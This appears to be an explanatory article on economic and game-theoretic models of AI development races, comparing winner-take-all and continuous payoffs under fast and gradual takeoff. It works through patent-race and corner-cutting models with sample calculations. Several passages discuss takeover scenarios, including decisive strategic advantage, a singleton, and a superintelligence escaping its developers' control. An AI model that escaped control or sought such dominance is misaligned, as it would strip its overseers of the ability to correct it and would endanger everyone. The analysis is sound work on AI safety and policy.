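# Winner-take-all and continuous payoffs in models of AI races, under fast and gradual takeoff

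## What a race model assumes about the reward for being ahead

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of competition between developers of a technology, in which each developer gains by being ahead. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study whether competition between AI companies, or between countries, leads them to neglect safety. The question drew wide attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. One obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh noted in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), is that each company may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. How much this matters depends on what a company loses by falling behind, and every race model makes an assumption about that loss. Some models give a single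 large prize to the first developer to cross a threshold, while others reward all developers continuously and give larger rewards to the more capable ones.

### Two developers, speed and safety

The simplest race has two players, A and B. Each divides a limited budget of researchers and computing power between capability research, which brings more powerful AI sooner, and safety research, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Corner-cutting means giving up safety work to gain speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early AI race model based on this trade-off, in which teams can improve their chance of finishing first by skimping on precautions.

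Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In Gan's race, laboratories hold their safety effort fixed, so extra capability research takes computing power away from customers. Faster progress can still increase the danger, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and a faster laboratory has less time to gain it before reaching each new level of capability.

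Many of these models express danger as a hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year, slightly less than 12 because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Gan also separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which continues during a pause in development, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which stops during a pause. In most AI race models, a catastrophe ruins every developer, whoever caused it, so a developer that speeds up gets the benefit itself but shares the added risk with its rivals.

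A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, whether for profit, power or survival. It can also reflect enmity, which is how much worse a developer considers a rival's success than its own. Modelers usually predict behavior from the payoffs by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a safe finish yields a reward worth 100 and that a catastrophe leaves both developers with nothing. Each developer can be careful or hurry. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one hurries and 30 percent if both do. If they make the same choice and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of taking the reward. If only one hurries and they avoid catastrophe, its chance is 80 percent in one of the last two columns of the table and 55 percent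 in the other, which is the only difference between those columns.

| A's choice | B's choice | Risk of catastrophe | A's expected payoff, if hurrying alone gives an 80% chance | A's expected payoff, if hurrying alone gives a 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | 45 | 45 |
| Hurry | Careful | 20% | 64 | 44 |
| Careful | Hurry | 20% | 16 | 36 |
| Hurry | Hurry | 30% | 35 | 35 |

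In the 80 percent version, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. It expects 64 rather than 45 if B is careful, and 35 rather than 16 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry, even though each then expects 35 and would expect 45 if both were careful. In the 55 percent version, each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does, though only by a point, so the only equilibrium is for both to be careful. The two versions differ only in how much a developer gains by being ahead, since the risks and the size of the reward are the same in both.

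### Takeoff and the prize

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Gan marks its start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and its end with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and leaves rivals little time to respond. A gradual takeoff takes years and has large economic and military effects along the way. One common test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before it first doubles within a single year. Some scenarios fall between fast and gradual, such as Gan's baseline, in which a takeoff at full speed takes 18 months.

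Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and a slow one as a continuous acceleration with many contributors. This contrast also suggests who gets the reward. Speed and concentration are separate properties, but writers on AI often treat them as one.

The idea that connects them is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, adds in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the term refers to an ability, which its holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use, or might try to use and fail.

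Bostrom's main argument that one project could gain such an advantage is that takeoff would be rapid, according to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that disputes this premise. If AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming within weeks, a rival two months behind has no time to copy the leader's methods or organize a coalition against it. Christiano described one way this could happen in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. Christiano thought this was unlikely and that the same change would matter much less if it came slowly. For anyone who expects a sudden change, a model with a single prize is a natural simplification, because whatever the developers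 earned beforehand is tiny compared with what the winner gets.

Rewards that continue throughout the race and rise with relative capability fit a gradual takeoff better than a prize at the end. Systems well short of the final threshold already bring in money and military power, so a developer has something to gain at every stage. Leads may also stay small. Kokotajlo (2019) summarized the gradualist case as expecting growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing one another's technology. Each project would have rivals only slightly less powerful than itself, and coalitions would form against whichever one led.

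### Four assumptions inside "winner-take-all"

The phrase "winner-take-all" tends to run together four assumptions that a modeler can make separately.

The term "winner-take-all" literally describes only how the reward is divided. With a winner-take-all payoff, one competitor receives everything, or almost everything. For example, two AI companies might compete for one exclusive contract to supply a country's armed forces. With a continuous payoff, each competitor's reward rises smoothly with its capability relative to its rivals, so the two companies might instead split the market for coding assistants 60 to 40. Economists made this distinction decades ago. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) takes up the economist Partha Dasgupta's distinction between "tournament" research competitions, which have winners and losers, and "non-tournament" ones, in which a firm's costs depend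 continuously on how much research it does and nobody wins or loses.

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning, which is separate from how the reward is divided. An AI company that releases its model a month before a rival might sign up nearly every customer, or only slightly more than half of them. A lottery is winner-take-all because one ticket takes the jackpot, but it is barely decisive because buying one more ticket than anyone else hardly improves the odds. Modelers represent decisiveness with a contest success function, a formula that turns efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning or shares of a prize. Because one formula can serve for both, division and decisiveness are easy to confuse. In the table above, an 80 percent chance of the whole reward is worth as much on average as a guaranteed 80 percent share of it. A company that cares only about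 average profit would be indifferent between them, but a government that fears total defeat would prefer the guaranteed share. Gan's model has separate parameters for the prize share and for how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates.

A modeler must also decide whether the game ends. The race might stop when some company first automates AI research, or companies might go on earning from one generation of models after another. A finish line is an event that stops the race and fixes the payoffs. The final prize is the payoff at that point, and an interim reward is profit or power that competitors receive in each period before it. In Gan's model, laboratories serve customers throughout the race, but their payoffs depend only on where they stand at the end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors earn profits at every date, and only a disaster ends the game. Even without a finish line,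 the division of rewards can be lopsided if whoever is ahead collects nearly all of that year's profit.

The remaining assumption is about whether the lead can change hands. An AI company that has fallen behind might overtake the leader with a better training method, or the leader's own AI might speed up its research so much that nobody ever catches up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, call such overtaking "leapfrogging" and distinguish it from luck. Where discovery is partly random, a firm that started late and always knows less than its rival may still make the discovery first, but this isn't leapfrogging, because the firm was never the favorite to win. Whether a lead can be reversed matters most in a race that continues, since first place this year is worth far more if it secures first place next year.

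If a developer held a decisive strategic advantage and used it, it would receive the whole reward, its lead would have decided the outcome, the contest would be over, and no rival could catch up. Writers who have this case in mind seldom treat these four assumptions separately, perhaps because they all hold at once. In less extreme cases, they can combine in almost any way.

### Patent races and contests

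The idea of a single prize reached AI from economic models of patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, as Lee and Wilde (1980) quote it in *Market structure and innovation*, the reward is a "constant, known, perpetual flow of rewards" that only the first firm to innovate receives. Income that continues forever can therefore be winner-take-all, if one firm gets all of it. Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz used the same kind of reward in a 1980 model, which Vickers writes as a stream of profits worth an amount V at the date of the invention, with nothing for the losers. Another 1980 paper by Dasgupta and Stiglitz uses a non-tournament model, so a reference to "Dasgupta and Stiglitz 1980" does not always mean a race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, made the reward an indivisible prize for the first of two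 players to reach a finishing line. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, combined chance in the research with competitors who react to each other, two features that most earlier work had treated separately. Vickers's 1985 doctoral thesis contains two races of this type. In one, the patent goes to the first firm to complete a given number of research stages. In the other, which is more like a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first player to get a given number of stages ahead.

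Contest models also come from the study of lobbying. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 game, as described in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994), two players bid for a political favor worth Q dollars. A higher bid improves a player's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, and both players pay their bids, win or lose. Like a patent, the favor cannot be divided. Tullock made the contest's decisiveness adjustable through an exponent, R, which sets how strongly spending affects the chance of winning.

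The largest difference between patent race models and AI race models is that competitors in an AI race share a danger. In a patent race, the loser forfeits only the prize and the money it spent on research. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from the older ones because research in theirs can cause a disaster that ends every firm's profits. With that danger present, the assumed reward for being ahead affects how much risk the competitors will impose on one another. Writers on AI hold three views about what that reward is.

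One view is that takeoff will be fast and the first developer to cross some threshold will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a single final prize describes the reward well. A second is that takeoff will be gradual and AI competition has no finish line, so developers will keep receiving profit and power according to their capabilities. The third is that takeoff speed does not determine how the rewards are divided. One developer might still gain a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff, as Kokotajlo argued in 2019 before revising the argument, and several developers might stay level in a fast one if they share or steal one another's advances.

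## The view that the first to cross a threshold takes everything

The case for modeling AI competition with a single prize begins with the speed of takeoff. Technological leads are usually short. In the historical examples in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to Katja Grace's summary, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length seldom matters much when a technology improves slowly, because the follower soon has something nearly as good. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on a rapid takeoff.

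Bostrom explains the speed of takeoff with an equation, which appears in *Superintelligence 6*, another post from Grace's reading group. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the optimization power behind the next one. Growth then accelerates, unless improvements become harder just as quickly. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of a few months, which many writers now call fast, is moderate on this scale.

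Acceleration favors the project that is ahead. Even if a second project begins its takeoff before the first has finished, the first may reach superintelligence while the second is still far below it. The gap also depends on how easily ideas spread between projects and on whether a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people with the same advantage to use it to form a "singleton", a single worldwide decision-maker powerful enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

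Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, give another reason to expect a threshold. In a naval arms race, every extra warship is worth something, although the hundredth adds less than the first. In a race to invent nuclear weapons, a country that has almost built one has gained very little. AI has features of both. Like extra warships, AI systems far short of any threshold are already useful, for tasks from defense to grading homework. But Stafford and Trager think AI is more like the race to invent nuclear weapons, because an AI that could improve itself might quickly gain extraordinary abilities.

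### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

If a follower is on the same growth path as the leader but L months behind, and capability doubles every T months, the leader has had L/T more doublings, so its capability is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. For a three-month lead, the ratio is as follows.

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
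|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| One month | 3 | 8 |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 |

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, halving it squares the ratio. Two people who agree on how far ahead in time a company is can therefore disagree greatly about the value of its lead if they assume different doubling times.

In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with the summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. It amounts to a little over 13 doublings, so the team would need a lead of about 13 years if capability doubled yearly, 13 months if it doubled monthly and 13 weeks if it doubled weekly. A project that already spent 100 billion dollars would need only a 100-fold gain, which takes fewer than seven doublings.

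A commenter on the same post objected that a project might only need to outmatch the armies able to stop it, rather than outproduce the world. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also needs large investments in personnel and equipment. He added that states would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take theirs.

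The ratio grows if doublings speed up, as in Bostrom's account, and shrinks if growth slows. If capability levels off at a ceiling, the follower gets there three months after the leader, and the ratio returns to one. A leader with an 8,000-fold advantage may therefore have only a few months to use it, either by building something lasting or by stopping the follower.

The premise of fast doubling has more support now than when Bostrom wrote. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop, and that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The arrival date alone is weak evidence about the size of the prize, since a takeoff that began in 2027 could still last for years. AI's effect on the pace of AI research matters more because it would shorten the doubling time.

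### What it takes to turn capability into domination

A leader with a large capability ratio still has to turn it into power over other states. The most detailed argument that it could do so is *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

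At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A three-month lead at that pace equals only two and a half years, and armies routinely fight opponents whose equipment is that much newer. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends on a faster process, in which AI goes from roughly human level to substantially superhuman within those months. The side in the lead might then shut down rival militaries by hacking, or threaten their leaders with small drone swarms, before it had deployed the AI widely.

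Nuclear weapons are a serious obstacle, because a state that can retaliate with them can deter a much stronger opponent. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The leader would need time to build most of this equipment. It would also need to be confident of stopping almost every warhead before attacking.

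Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies affect the balance of power, doubts that any of this could happen in weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding points out that electrification took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons, but allows that AI could be different if it improves itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. These are good objections to the view that any lead is decisive, but they are weaker against the claim that an 8,000-fold lead would be, since a leader that far ahead might work around some of the slow steps.

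The view also assumes that rivals can't copy or interrupt the leader's work. Aschenbrenner thinks that, with the security American laboratories had in 2024, China could steal their key algorithms or the trained models themselves. A stolen model would erase almost all of a three-month lead, however fast the doubling. The leader must also be able to control the AI, or the advantage will belong to the AI rather than to its developer.

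Not everyone who argues for staying ahead needs every step of this argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must keep their lead because AI will soon be powerful enough to "alter the balance of power among nations". Such a shift would be a large reward for the leader, but a state could lose a great deal of influence without losing everything.

### A race with one prize

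Armstrong and colleagues built their model for the case in which the first AI is extremely powerful. Each of n teams draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

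A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing when the AI is safe, so it measures how unequal the prize is. At an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing, and another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster. At 0, a team does not care which team succeeds. At 0.5, the loser gets half as much as the winner, and two selfish companies would behave the same way if they expected the winner to get two-thirds of a fixed prize and the loser one-third.

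µ sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if µ is also 1, that is enough to make up the whole difference between the least and the most capable team possible. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know, and can be worked out by hand by finding when neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

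If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, it also wins the cases it would have lost by less than ε, which have a probability of ε. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, so the team gains ε × s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 1/(2e). At an enmity of 1, safety is therefore 0.5 and the risk is 0.5. At an enmity of 0.5, safety is 1 and the risk is 0.

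If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risk. Suppose a team with capability x chooses a safety level of kx, where k is a constant. Its score is (1 − k)x, so lowering safety by ε lets it beat rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The gain is εekx/(1 − k), and the loss is εx, since the team already had a probability x of winning. Setting them equal gives k = 1/(1 + e). With two teams, the more capable one wins, and its average capability is 2/3. The risk is therefore 1 − (2/3)/(1 + e), which is 0.67 at an enmity of 1 and 0.56 at 0.5.

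If both capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the weaker team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as safe as s = Δ/e without provoking the weaker team into overtaking it, or completely safe if the gap is larger than e. The average gap is 1/3, so at an enmity of 1 the average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 0.67. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes risks only when the gap is below one-half, and the average risk over all gaps is 0.42.

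These results agree with the paper's general formulas. When µ is small enough that teams always take some risk, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) with no information, 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] with private information, and 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] with public information. The public-information formula has an extra term, (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n], if µ is greater than e. The table adds the values for five teams.

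| What a team knows (µ = 1) | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Every team's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A more equal prize reduces the risk in every row, but by very different amounts. With two teams, halving enmity removes all the risk if nobody has any information, but only about a sixth of it if each team knows its own capability. The private-information formula implies that the risk stays close to one-third as enmity approaches zero, because every team's score is then almost the same and a team that becomes a little more careful loses to a less capable and less careful one.

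Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasize that information can be dangerous, because their model is always safest when teams have none. Whether public information is worse than private information depends on the other parameters. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.42 with public information. Raising µ reduces the risk throughout, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

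The model is useful for isolating the effect of an unequal prize, but not for estimating probabilities in real AI races. Teams choose only once, the highest score always wins, and nobody earns anything before the finish or learns to make AI safer along the way. The model also makes the strong assumption that recklessness can outweigh the largest possible difference in ability, which is a major reason the numbers in the table are so high.

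### Why more companies can mean more haste

In the table, the danger is greater with five teams than with two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it delays AGI and lowers the firm's chance of being first.

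When the same resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. This can happen if, for example, each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A single firm is certain to be first, so going faster does not raise its chance. With two equal firms, a firm that becomes 1 percent faster raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent. With ten, it raises its chance by about 0.9 percent, because the other nine together start with a 90 percent chance of winning. Safety spending does not become more valuable to the firm in the same way, so firms shift resources toward speed.

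Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms exceeds a critical market size. Firms still race beyond that point. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

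To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If AGI carries a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, its expected value is −20 even for the firm that develops it, and all five firms in the market would be better off if nobody developed it. But a firm that stays out while the others continue still faces the risk of catastrophe, and expects −60. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects −52. Joining is better unless the firm's absence would bring the risk below 52 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's payoffs cannot produce this result, because nothing in their model is worse than 0 and the teams cannot leave AI undeveloped.

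When every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner on average, whatever the size of the market. The effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. Below the critical market size, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, while above it a catastrophe becomes more likely. The number of competitors and the amount of computing power are therefore not interchangeable measures of how dangerous a race is.

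The finding that more competitors are worse does not hold in every race with a single prize. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyzes players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two players creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Adding teams can also reduce the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's private-information case, when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only teams with low capability take risks there, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two.

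### When a competitor that is behind will gamble

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public-information case implies that close races are the most dangerous, because the leader takes more safety precautions as its lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that this can reverse when the race unfolds over time and a competitor can win from behind.

In their model, two states learn about a technology in three steps. Each period, a state has some chance of moving up a step and decides whether to wait or deploy the technology. It can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or, once it has reached the second step, a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. A state that reaches the third step can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get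 −1 after a disaster. These are Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity (e) means the same thing in both models.

The incentive to deploy early is easiest to calculate when the states are level. If both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. Suppose one state instead deploys the weaker version now, with a disaster risk of d and a probability p that the attempt ends the race, by victory or disaster. It avoids the expected loss of e/2 with probability p, but adds an expected loss of d. Deploying early is therefore better if e × p is greater than 2d. With a disaster risk of 1 percent, both states wait as long as e × p is no more than 0.02.

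When e × p is slightly above that level, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because tied states will deploy the weaker version, while a state that has fallen behind will deploy nothing, since its best technology is too dangerous and too unlikely to succeed. Above a second, higher cutoff, the laggard will take a serious risk of disaster rather than wait and probably lose. It would become more careful if it caught up, since it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for a limited range of the model's other values, and their calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

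In one analogy, the laggard is a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have too much to lose by cheating, and a runner who is far behind gives up, but one who is moderately far behind may cheat. The leader may respond by deploying earlier too, because winning ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster.

An unequal prize thus affects both how hard competitors push and whether a large lead makes the race safer. A large lead helps when losing is moderately bad, but when losing is close to ruin, it can leave a capable rival with nothing to gain from caution. Advocates of the winner-take-all view usually assume that losing is close to ruin, so a plan to make AI safer by getting further ahead has to account for what the rival will do.

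Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, a disaster risk above about 20 percent per attempt discourages both states from using their most powerful versions early. If safety research reduces the risk per attempt to just under 17 percent, both states use those versions at every stage, which can raise the total risk. Further safety improvements then reduce it.

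### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the winner-take-all premise to argue against acting on it. Advocates of a national race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. The first assumption requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence and a very rapid jump in military capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

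A nuclear-armed rival would see a project that could disarm it as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project finished. The state running the project could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then it would have no rival to race against. The project's data centers and energy use would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. Rivals could erase the lead by stealing the technology, and preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

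The other dangers come after the race. An AI that could overpower every military would be disastrous if its developers lost control of it, and the rapid improvement that made it so powerful would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even an AI that obeyed its developers would give a few people overwhelming power inside their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

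Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Verification could therefore be enough even if it were far from perfect.

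That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it is 8 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 33 percent confident that its rival won't race, and if it is 9, more than 50 percent. Above 10, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff at 2 because they think a state racing alone would still face war, loss of control and concentrated power. Someone who considers those dangers moderate and expects lasting security from victory would choose a much higher number. Their argument is therefore stronger against people who think superintelligence would be hard to control than against those who think the control problem is mostly solved.

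They also give an example in which racing is rational. A state believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that a rival has a 20 percent chance of building one if the state does not. If the state considers those outcomes equally bad, it should build. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the rival's chance below 10 percent.

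Aschenbrenner, writing before Katzke and Futerman, anticipated their argument and gave the best reply to it. He accepts that a close race would be extremely dangerous but doubts that a treaty could prevent one. He argues that each side could easily break out of the agreement, and would have a strong incentive to do so if being months behind could mean being behind forever. He thinks it is safer for democracies to gain a large lead and then "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months during the takeoff to work on safety. A state could delay that long and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month lead.

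The doubling-time arithmetic supports the point about treaties. If capability doubled weekly, a state that cheated for four weeks before anyone noticed would be 16 times as capable as one that had made no progress. With yearly doubling, it would be only about 5 percent more capable. The fast growth that makes the prize decisive therefore also makes late detection dangerous, and inspectors would need to find violations within days. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centers, which other states could see long before the final weeks. They concede that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power.

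The plan to use a large lead for safety resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public-information case, where a leader that is far enough ahead can choose complete safety without losing the race. But a rival that expected to lose everything would not simply wait during the six-month delay. It could steal the leader's models, attack its data centers or deploy something dangerous of its own, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. Aschenbrenner's reply shows that restraint would be hard to sustain, but it doesn't show that using a large lead peacefully would be any easier.

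Much depends on whether governments believe in a decisive prize. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said on November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, but did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may be competing for something much smaller than the prize in these models.

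## The view that AI competition has no finish line

Companies and countries have competed over most important technologies without anyone winning outright. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander notes that Thomas Edison and Henry Ford became rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars, and neither invention changed the overall balance of power. If AI follows this pattern, a model with one final prize misrepresents what developers are competing for.

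### Why an AI lead might not last

The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson make a detailed case for this view in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). They respond to American officials who cite a race against China as a reason to regulate AI lightly.

Arbel and Tokson start with military power. The space race had a clear end because only one country could be the first to land people on the Moon, but military AI has no equivalent moment. A better system helps an army until its opponent builds or copies something similar, and then both work on the next one. They think a country could win only by using a temporary advantage to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watching it, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted.

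This describes a finish line rather than ruling one out, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could do these things. But its government would have to choose to attack or threaten a country that was at peace with it.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals. Companies publish research, release models that anyone can download and lose employees to competitors. Rivals can distill a model, which means training their own on its answers, and spies can steal one. Even a secretive company reveals that an approach works when it releases a product. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth investing in. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

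In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that a country that is first to a narrow military application of AI may struggle to stay ahead. Stealth technology has a purely military purpose, but the algorithms that armies use may be closely related to those that shops and stock traders use, in which case they will spread quickly.

Some technologies leak much less. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and hard-to-teach manufacturing skills these technologies require. They accept that much of the American lead in AI before o1 also rested on chips, data and money, but think o1 shifted the contest toward algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate on their own.

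In commercial markets, a company can turn an early lead into a lasting one if its product has strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. For example, people join the social network their friends already use. AI models have much weaker network effects, and customers can easily switch between them. Customers also care about price, speed and reliability, so they don't always want the most capable model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and that some companies might still be able to protect their position.

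Self-improving AI is a greater challenge to their view, because a small lead could then grow. They reply that technologies usually meet diminishing returns. For example, more computing power makes models better, but each further improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in computing power than the last.

Whether diminishing returns would erase a lead depends on how quickly they set in. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to that of a follower three months behind stays constant. If capability instead rises from zero by one unit a month, the ratio after t months is t/(t − 3). The leader is twice as capable as the follower after six months, but only 11 percent more capable after 30. The follower nearly catches up, but by then the leader has had months to use its advantage.

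Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the main limits on self-improvement. This is in tension with their claim that knowledge leaks, because knowledge of chip-making is among the least likely to leak. If self-improving AI made algorithms plentiful and chips scarce, the country with more chips could have a lasting lead, like the one in lithography that has held for decades. They think China's rapid expansion of its power supply might offset an American advantage in chips. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend on which resources each country is short of.

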